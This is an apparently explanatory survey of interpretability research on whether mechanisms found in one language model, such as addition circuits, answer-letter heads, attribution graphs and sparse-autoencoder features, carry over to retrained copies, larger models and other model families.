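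In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the representation as a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. A number's position around the helix gives its remainder, and its height gives its size. According to *Close enough?*, their main result is that the model builds the helix for $a+b$ by manipulating the helices for $a$ and $b$, and that the helix has a causal role in addition. This is the nearest counterpart in a language model to the clock.

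Nikankin and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models solve arithmetic with a less orderly mechanism, a "bag of heuristics" in which many neurons each apply a simple rule. For example, one neuron in layer 30 raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005". They classify it as responding both to a digit pattern in the result and to results between 4 and 6.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how the internal features of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another on particular prompts. The model adds along parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that works out its last digit. A blog review of the paper describes features that work like entries in an addition table, including one that responds when the inputs end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers that end in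 5. *Language model mysteries revealed*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's forum, cautions that these methods capture only part of the model's computation.

### Whether the accounts conflict

All four accounts divide the work in a similar way:

| Account | Size of the answer | Last digits of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier features | Slow waves | Fast waves |
| Helix | Height | Position around the circle |
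| Heuristics | Neurons for a range of results | Neurons for digit patterns |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Path that estimates | Path for the last digit |

Some of the apparent disagreement is about how to describe the same behavior. A neuron that responds to every result ending in 5 could support both accounts. It follows a rule that is easy to state, so it counts as a heuristic. It also responds to every tenth number, so a Fourier analysis would show it as a combination of waves with periods of 10, 5 and so on.

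The addition table and the clock or helix differ in how the model gets from the inputs to the answer. A table has separate entries for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, although both sums end in 5, while a clock or helix applies the same general rule to both pairs. An experiment could distinguish the two. If the model uses a table, disabling the feature for 6 and 9 should disrupt 36 + 59 but leave 37 + 58 almost unaffected. If it uses a clock, removing the wave with a period of 10 should disrupt both.

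The accounts also come from different models and methods. One model may rely on a table and another on a helix, or one model may use both. Such differences do occur in toy networks, where Zhong and colleagues could change the algorithm just by changing the strength of attention. The accounts' agreement on the division between size and last digit is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because any system that adds decimal numbers needs some way to produce both.

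### What the toy networks predicted

The toy result was most useful as a guide to how language models represent numbers. It gave researchers reason to look for waves and circles, and they found them in language models trained on ordinary text. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that Fourier structure is universal in the number representations it studied, but that a geometry in which straight boundaries can separate the numbers into classes emerged only with certain data, architectures, tokenizers and training methods. Two models can therefore have the same waves in their embeddings and still differ in what later layers can easily do with them. The clock and pizza algorithms are a small-scale example, since both start from a circle but compute the sum differently.

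*Convergent Evolution* also helps explain when to expect something like the toy algorithm. It studies models trained from scratch on addition with different tokenizers, which divide text into tokens. If a tokenizer splits long numbers into blocks of three digits, the model has to produce each block of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000. For example, to add 250,738 and 100,450, it adds 738 and 450 to get 1,188, writes 188 and carries 1. These models developed circular representations. When the whole answer was a single token, several strategies could work, and the representations varied with the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters during training. This finding is more useful than a yes-or-no answer on universality because researchers can check how a new model tokenizes numbers before examining its internals.

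The toy networks never had to learn carrying, which is part of ordinary addition. *Close enough?* describes research in which language models work digit by digit, with separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a three-digit number is a single token. It also describes an account in which wrong answers to ten-digit sums are often off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. Neither the clock nor the pizza algorithm gave any reason to expect this kind of error.

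*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as months, weekdays and hours, although these are modular and seem to suit the toy algorithm best. To find the month five months after October, a model that worked this way would add 10 and 5 to get 15, then convert 15 to March, instead of moving five steps around a twelve-month circle. This is plausibly because a language model is trained on far more ordinary sums than questions about months, so it already has a method it can adapt. A toy network trained on one task has no other method to reuse, so studying it alone could not have revealed this possibility.

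## Mechanisms studied directly in large models

Toy networks and small language models can mislead researchers about large ones, so an obvious alternative is to study the large model itself. Olah and colleagues expected researchers to fall back on this if universality turned out to be mostly false. Studying the large model directly removes the need to extrapolate across model sizes. But each finding still comes from particular prompts, and developers keep replacing their models, so it may not hold for other prompts or later models.

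### How Chinchilla picks an answer letter

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. It has 5,120 attention heads (64 in each of 80 layers), compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. They gave it multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers subjects from high school biology to accounting, using six topics on which it did well. They examined only how the model gets from the right answer to its letter, not how it knows the answer.

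No smaller model in the family could have stood in for Chinchilla, because the smaller ones can't do the task:

| Chinchilla model | Accuracy when scored on the letter | Accuracy when scored on the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would give 25%. The 7B model seems to have learned a few of the answers but can't match them to letters. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard for a network.

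Lieberum and colleagues began with the parts of the model that act directly on the logits for A, B, C and D. On average over 128 prompts, 45 parts (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Patching all 45 from one question into another with a different answer recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first question's answer. When they patched the parts one at a time, the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and they had no satisfying explanation for this.

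The correct letter heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's logit. They rely on earlier heads that gather information from the text of the right answer. Lieberum and colleagues call these earlier heads content gatherers, and Merullo and colleagues use the same name for heads with a similar function in GPT-2 medium.

### Testing what the heads represent

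To find out what the correct letter heads respond to, Lieberum and colleagues looked at how they decide where to attend. A head computes a vector called a query at the current position and another called a key at each earlier position. It attends most to the position whose key has the largest dot product with the query. Using 1,024 prompts, they split each query $q$ into an average $\bar{q}$ and a remainder $\tilde{q}$ specific to the prompt, and split each key $k$ in the same way. The dot product then has three parts:

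$$q \cdot k = q \cdot \bar{k} + \bar{q} \cdot \tilde{k} + \tilde{q} \cdot \tilde{k}$$

The first term is the same for all four labels, so it can't distinguish between them. Of the other two terms, only the last contained significant information about the right answer.

They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these remainders varied most. Three directions captured about 65% to 80% of the variation. Patching in attention computed from these three directions alone had as large an effect as using the full vectors.

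In this small space, the keys for A, B, C and D form four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the clusters meant "first item in a list", "second item" and so on. But the second option in an ordinary question is always labelled B, so they couldn't tell from such questions whether a head was tracking the position or the letter. They therefore changed the prompts and repeated the patching test.

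| Change to the prompt | Result with the three directions |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between options, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | Recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 as labels | The heads seemed to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla itself did badly |

When random letters replaced A to D as labels, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions but lay closer to their averages. The heads therefore seem to use both a general signal for an item's place in a list and something specific to the letters A to D. Alternatively, the signal may be entirely general but weaker for unfamiliar labels, because Chinchilla has seen far more lists labelled A to D.

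The finding did transfer to different content. Lieberum and colleagues wrote artificial questions that can be answered without factual knowledge, by picking the option that matches a given word. When the options had the usual labels, largely the same heads were responsible for the answer.

The methods worked at 70 billion parameters, but changing the labels showed that the interpretation was only partly right. This problem arose because one kind of prompt could not distinguish between two explanations, not because of the model's size. Lieberum and colleagues limit their conclusions about the heads to the exact distribution of prompts they tested, and leave open whether other models use a similar algorithm.

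### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Two years later, Anthropic researchers used a different method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a second paper, by Lindsey and colleagues, applies it to a series of case studies. Both papers start from the problem that a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things.

To avoid this problem, they trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which only a small number were active on any one token. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. In a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test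 used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original, and hold attention fixed at the pattern it had on that prompt. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only for that prompt. An attribution graph then shows how its features affect one another. The strength of the link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

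$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the first feature is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection between them. The full graph can have millions of links, so the researchers prune it and group related features by hand.

One prompt that Lindsey and colleagues studied was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they tested it by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about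 Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step on this prompt, but weaker evidence for the rest of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, tried different layers and reported the one with the largest effect. In the 18-layer model, the graphs predicted fairly well how ablating one feature would affect another (a rank correlation of 0.72). But when they made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement model, the differences between the two models' responses grew quickly over later layers.

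### How many prompts the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call their published examples "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate more widely but can't guarantee it, and they describe the examples as a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools.

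This resembles Allcott's site-selection bias, and the direction of the bias is partly known. The graphs treat attention as given, so they work best on prompts where the interesting step happens outside attention. They clearly fail on multiple-choice questions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature that was active on the right option, but not how the model identified that option as correct. In Chinchilla, the central step was choosing where to attend, which these graphs leave out, so they can't show whether the two models choose letters in the same way. Anthropic researchers have since extended the method to attention.

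Comparing graphs for different prompts is also difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. The transcoder had split what might be one concept into many narrower features, and larger transcoders split it further. Two prompts could therefore use the same mechanism and still produce graphs with few features in common. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat the amount of generalisation they found as a lower bound.

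"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports some mechanisms that held across prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same features for a concept in different languages, and these shared features were more common than in a smaller model. It also uses its addition features in contexts that don't look like arithmetic problems. The planning result was less consistent. When writing a rhyming couplet, the model often activated features for a possible rhyme before starting the second line, and these features affected the words it wrote. But the researchers found such features in only about half the poems they investigated. Either the model doesn't always plan ahead or the transcoder missed some of the planned words.

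### Attribution graphs in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, but Anthropic released a library that generates attribution graphs for open models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Lin (2025) announced that work in *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!*, and by then the site could also generate graphs for Alibaba's Qwen3 4B.

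Other groups have extended the method and applied it beyond Anthropic's models. *ADAG* (2026) uses individual neurons in place of transcoder features and applies the method to questions about capitals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders, which was one of the most resource-intensive parts of the original work. Running the method on another model is only the first step in testing whether a mechanism transfers.

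Planning is a useful test case because researchers have defined what would count as finding it again. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that, for Hanna and Ameisen, a model plans a rhyme only if it represents the word before producing it and that representation affects whether it produces the word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) built graphs for Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. If planning does emerge with scale, as the title claims, studying only the smallest models could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that language models don't plan. That supports studying large models directly, but it also means that a mechanism found in a large model may be missing from smaller models in the same family.

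### A workspace in several Claude models

An attribution graph describes one prompt, whereas a more recent Anthropic method averages over many. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal representations that a model is in a position to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same position or later ones:

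$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the average is taken over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

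In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens ranked "soccer" highly before the model answered. When they swapped the lens directions for "soccer" and "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They repeated such swaps across 14 categories, then divided the model's representation of each concept into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

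This result is less surprising than it looks, because the lens selects directions for their effect on output words. Experiments in which the model has no reason to say the word are more informative. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared on the lens's list. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. They also report that suppressing the lens directions leaves the model fluent but makes complex internal reasoning harder. They therefore argue that the directions act like a global workspace, which in one theory of the brain is a shared store that many separate processes can use.

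They tested transfer more widely than the earlier large-model studies did. The experiments on reporting and controlling thoughts alone used six kinds of prompt:

- naming an item from a category
- reporting a concept that the researchers had injected
- holding a concept in mind while copying text
- doing arithmetic while copying text
- counting the characters in a line
- reading the same passage with different questions in mind

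Most results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the key ones in Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and ran some analyses on Opus 4.6, so the evidence covers four models, all from one developer. The effect's strength varied across the models. When told to think about something, larger models tended to show it in the lens more often.

Outside researchers have begun to examine the finding. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from invited experts, including Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. They based their response, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, on exchanges with one of the paper's researchers while the paper was still being revised, partly because of their questions. Their response is useful scrutiny but not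 an independent replication.

Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and Neuronpedia hosts lens readouts for others. These are early signs that the tool works outside Claude. A fuller test would repeat the swaps and the suppression experiment in another developer's model, using a lens calculated from that model's weights. Even then, a negative result could mean either that the model has no workspace or that the lens missed it. Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens an incomplete guide to the workspace, partly because it can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token.

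## The same architecture trained again from another random start

Claude Sonnet, Haiku and Opus differ in several ways, so if a mechanism appeared in one and not in another, it would be hard to say why. Changing only the random seed gives a cleaner comparison, because the two networks share an architecture and training text. They differ only in their initial parameters and, in some studies, in the order of the training text.

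A new seed is also the mildest test of whether a finding carries over to another model. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) assume this is the smallest change a researcher can make. They use the similarity between retrained networks as a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect after larger changes, such as new data or a new size. A finding can still fail this test, since a new seed was enough to change the frequencies and representations that toy networks learned.

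### Finding the counterpart of a part

To compare two retrained networks, researchers must first work out which parts correspond. The numbering of neurons within an MLP and of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights, for example, leaves the MLP's output unchanged, so comparing parts by number could make identical networks look different.

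The simplest way to match parts between two networks is to pair each part with the most similar part in the other network, so several parts can share one counterpart. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Because both methods select for similarity, they will find some by chance, especially when there are thousands of candidates. A similarity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing roughly how high unrelated parts would score.

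### Attention heads

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these retraining experiments in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 24 configurations of GPT-like models, with two, four or eight layers, 50 times each. They also trained two versions of GPT-2 small five times each.

They scored a head's stability in four steps:

1. Run a prompt through two networks and record how much attention the head in the first network, and a head in the same layer of the second, pay from each token to each earlier one. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights, which is 1 if they are proportional.
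2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat for every head in that layer of the second network, and keep the highest average.
4. Repeat for every other retrained network, and average the results.

In symbols, the stability of head $i$ in network $m$ is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\,\max_j\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\left(A_i^{m}(p),\,A_j^{n}(p)\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of networks, $P$ is the set of prompts and $A(p)$ is a head's attention weights on prompt $p$. Suppose a layer has three heads, and a head's average similarities to those in a second network are 0.55, 0.82 and 0.40. Its score for that network is 0.82. If its best match in a third network scores 0.74, its stability is 0.78.

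In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the output. Deeper models generally had a wider gap between their most and least stable layers. Allowing a head to match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so the dip is not simply due to heads moving to a different layer.

Any two heads will score above zero, because attention weights are never negative and the first token can attend only to itself. A score of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that the heads are 70% the same. In a short prompt, a head also has few tokens to attend to, which may partly explain why stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. The score also depends on how much the heads within a layer vary. If they all attend in much the same way, any of them will be a good match. Heads in early and late layers resembled others in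 their layer more than heads in the middle layers did.

The optimizer also affected stability. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable, so Bali and colleagues trained each design with both Adam and AdamW. AdamW adds a form of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly throughout training. AdamW clearly improved stability in the eight- and twelve-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without them, and made little difference to how well the models predicted text. Developers commonly use weight decay for large language models, so the figure of 0.70, from a model trained with Adam, may be too pessimistic for those models.

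The residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads that write to it, but the researchers measured its stability with a different method, centred kernel alignment. This method measures whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. It ignores any rotation of the internal space and doesn't require matching individual parts. The result is good evidence that retrained networks organise information similarly, but the size of the gap between the two scores has no clear meaning.

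Similar attention patterns do not prove similar function. Attention weights show which tokens a head attends to, but not what information it copies from them. Two heads could both attend to the previous token, with one copying which word it was and the other copying only whether it was a comma. To test function, the researchers would have to ablate or patch the matched heads and compare the effects across networks. They did ablate heads, but only to see whether unstable heads matter within one network. In later layers, removing a less stable head tended to do more damage. The correlations were small and noisy, so they only weakly support the researchers' suggestion that the most important components may be the hardest to replicate.

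### When a head appears and where

A head may be easier to recognise by a simple job than by its whole attention pattern. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He ran 16 checkpoints of each network on ten English stories. For every head, he calculated the average share of attention that went to the preceding token:

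$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in a sentence and $A_h(i,i-1)$ is the attention from token $i$ to the one before it. Plotting the highest score in the network at each checkpoint shows how this kind of attention develops.

The curves were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds at the same model size and 0.95 between different sizes. They rose at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, though larger models started the rise slightly earlier and reached a higher peak. The position of the strongest heads was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others, and there was little agreement between model sizes.

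The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Most of the 16 checkpoints came from the first 1,000 steps, so any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. Taking the highest score also hides how many such heads a network has. The result therefore supports only the narrow claim that at least one head of this type appears around the expected point in training. Trott notes that he examined only where the heads attend and did not test their role in the model's predictions.

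A smaller study supports the same conclusion about development more generally. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained four copies of a two-layer, 3-million-parameter model with different starting parameters and data order. They measured how each of the 16 heads affects the prediction of individual tokens, then mapped the tokens so that those with similar measurements were close together. Tokens of the same kind, such as word endings or repeated phrases, appeared in similar parts of the map in all four copies. The maps also developed in similar ways, with some differences. The comparison was largely visual, so it is better evidence of a common layout than of matching parts.

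### Individual neurons

Neurons agreed much less across copies. Gurnee and colleagues studied five retrained copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and ran supporting experiments on Pythia-160M. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens, then found its most strongly correlated match in each of the other copies. To allow for chance, they repeated the search after replacing the other copy's neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation with its best matches exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

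By that standard, 1.2% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 medium, 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled place to set the threshold, and they could not explain why the share was so much higher in GPT-2 small. Larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but testing this would require retraining larger models.

The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a neuron responded most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to words that begin with it. Others responded to medical text or to a comma in the previous position. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, found that such neurons appear early in training and that over 80% of them remain universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increased the models' loss,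 so they affect predictions.

The networks may learn the same things despite the low percentages. Many neurons respond to several unrelated properties, and two networks could divide the same properties among their neurons differently. A fairer comparison would first separate the individual properties from the neurons' activity, then compare the properties.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

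Researchers often attempt this separation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. Unlike the cross-layer transcoder used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an autoencoder reconstructs its own input. For an activation $h$, it calculates

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $h$ into a long list of feature strengths, $z$, and the function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation, $\hat{h}$, by adding up one direction for each active feature. Training makes $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible while using few features at a time, in the hope that each feature will represent one understandable property.

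An autoencoder also has a random start, so if a researcher retrains a language model, trains a new autoencoder on it and finds different features, either the model or the autoencoder could be responsible. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) isolated the autoencoder's contribution by changing only its seed and keeping the language model, the data and the order of the data fixed.

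A feature counted as shared if the Hungarian algorithm matched it to the same partner for both encoder and decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained from different random starts on the same MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one were missing from all the others. In Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30%. That drop can't be attributed to the larger language model alone, because autoencoders with more features also agreed less when the language model stayed the same.

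Older autoencoders that use ReLU were more consistent than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Longer training also increased the overlap. Features that appeared in only one autoencoder tended to be harder to interpret, but some had convincing explanations, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A feature with a clear interpretation therefore may not reappear in another autoencoder, even one trained on the same network.

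Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more encouraging account of the mismatch. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature in one had a close match in about 75% of the other 95. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. That average is not directly comparable with the 42% in Pythia, because the models, the number of features and the matching rules differ.

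Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable features, taking four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still worsened both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more. Unstable features more often responded to surface details. Automatic explanations mentioned a substring for 39% of them, compared with 11% of stable features.

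The unstable features from different seeds pointed in different directions but, as a group, covered much the same region of the internal space. For comparison, one autoencoder might describe movement on a flat surface with north and east, and another with north-east and south-east. The two pairs share no direction, but both describe the same surface. The researchers reproduced this effect in an artificial dataset whose true features they knew, where the autoencoders recovered the region but not the individual features.

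As with circuit searches, researchers who compare retrained language models therefore need to know how much the tool's results vary on a single network. In an invented example, two autoencoders share 42% of their features when trained on the same network and 38% when trained on different ones. Retraining the language model would then explain little of the mismatch.

### Do seeds differ by a rotation?

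Another obstacle to using directions across networks is that the task does not determine how a network's residual stream is oriented. Leaving aside normalisation, someone could rotate a transformer's whole residual stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get exactly the same outputs. Similarly, two maps of a city can show the same streets with north at the top of one and east at the top of the other.

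McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, claims that networks with different seeds compute the same function in internal spaces that differ by a random rotation. He tested this on small transformers that process brackets, each with 104,000 parameters, and on nine seeds of Pythia-70M. For each pair of networks, he ran the same text through both and calculated the rotation that best aligned their activations. He then applied an autoencoder trained on one network to the other, with and without this correction. These are the ranges of results across layers and networks:

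| Measure | Bracket networks | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after rotation | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of feature activity before rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of feature activity after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

Without the rotation, the autoencoder's reconstructions at most internal layers were worse than guessing the average activation, so the rotation removes a real mismatch. The rotations looked random in several statistical tests, as one would expect if training sets the orientation of the space at random.

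However, good reconstruction is weak evidence of shared features. In the bracket networks, the autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Comparing feature activity is a better test because it shows whether a feature responds to the same tokens in both networks. On Pythia-70M, correlations in feature activity stayed below 0.45 on average even after the rotation, which leaves much of the difference between the networks unexplained. McCann describes the remainder as small, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

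His test of causal effects also failed. He aligned the weights of two bracket networks and used the effect of ablating each of ten components in one to predict the effects in the other. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69, far below the 0.99 threshold he had set in advance. A claim about what a component does in one network could therefore be wrong about its counterpart in another, even though the two networks behave almost identically.

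Before any rotation, at least 98% of autoencoder features at some layers had a reasonably close match in the other network by decoder direction. This is puzzling because, if the networks differ by a random rotation, even shared features should point in unrelated directions. The autoencoders may have started from the same random parameters and stayed partly similar, a problem that Paulo and Belrose suspect in other work on matching features. Whatever the explanation, the decoder match is not good evidence that the networks share features.

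Correcting for rotation before comparing directions is useful, but the rotation account comes from a single-author preprint that covers only very small models. McCann leaves tests on models above 10 billion parameters to future work. He also recommends rotating steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change behaviour, before moving them to another network. His reported experiments showed the problem with moving them unrotated, but did not test whether rotation fixes it.

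### Which descriptions survive retraining

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four things that two networks might share: their outputs, the steps that produce those outputs, the information in their activations, and the individual parts that carry out the computation. Retraining preserves the outputs best. A network's broad organisation is the most stable internal property, including which types of parts it has, roughly when they form, and how its activations relate to one another. Individual neurons are the least stable, and single autoencoder features can change even when the network doesn't.

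In the GPT-2 study, few individual neurons matched across the five copies of GPT-2 medium, but the types of neuron were distributed through the layers in a very consistent way. From about halfway through the network, neurons that raise the scores of a set of related words, such as years, became more common. At the very end, neurons that lower such scores outnumbered them. The researchers found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

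Broad descriptions are more stable partly because they ignore more differences. Centred kernel alignment ignores rotation, and Trott's curves ignore which head has the highest score. The shared steps of a computation matter most for a circuit finding, but these studies tested them least. None of the language model studies traced a complete circuit in one network and then repeated the same interventions on its counterpart in a retrained copy.

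## The same task compared across model families

Models from different developers usually differ in architecture, training text, tokenizer and random seed, so a circuit that appears in two of them does so despite many differences.

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, listed at ICLR in 2026, studied how models from several families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, compare two numbers. In Qwen models of different sizes, a small set of attention heads supplied the information needed for the answer. In the other families, this information appeared much earlier, and many components each carried part of it. Two models can therefore both compare numbers well without sharing a circuit. The agreement among the Qwen models is less surprising, because a developer tends to reuse training data and methods from one model to the next.

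### Ablation counts in Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, proposes that much of the difference between families comes from whether attention heads share keys and values. In ordinary multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own queries, keys and values, where a value is the information the head copies from a position. In grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses, several heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads and two shared sets, so six heads use each set.

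Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to remove 80% of a model's performance. The tasks were indirect object identification, induction on random tokens, and recall of facts such as the capital of France. He tested recall first on the facts each model knew, then on the facts every model in the family knew.

| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Facts the model knew | Facts the whole family knew |
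|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

He concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates a circuit in very few heads, and that this matters more than model size. Many large models now use grouped-query attention or something similar, so he expects them to be easier to analyse than researchers assume.

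However, the ablation counts are not directly comparable, because each ablation in Qwen disables a set of values shared by six or seven heads and so removes all of them. Counted in heads, the indirect object result reverses, with six or seven in Qwen and two to five in Pythia. The six induction ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B could affect from six to 36 heads, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B. Only the factual recall result clearly holds when heads are counted, and even there Pythia-6.9B required just four ablations on the facts it could recall.

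Venkatesh also reports what he calls a phase transition in factual recall as Qwen2.5 gets larger. Disabling all attention heads in the first layer cut accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. Three sizes are too few to show whether the change is sudden or gradual. The paper is also inconsistent about the smallest model, which needs one ablation according to the results table and eight according to the text.

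The first-layer heads may not form a circuit for facts. In each of the two larger Qwen models, the same group of first-layer heads was also the most important for indirect objects. Every later layer depends on the first, so disabling a quarter or half of its heads may damage the model in general. Venkatesh's control, ablating a random head from the middle of the network, doesn't test this possibility.

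He also claims that Qwen's circuits stay the same when the facts change, while Pythia's move. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, the most important head was in layer 4 for one set of facts and layer 16 for the other. But the two sets differed much more for Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-1.4B, where the shared facts made up only 24% and 32% of those the model knew, compared with 70% to 86% for the Qwen models. In Pythia-160M, where the figure was 92%, the ablation count didn't change either.

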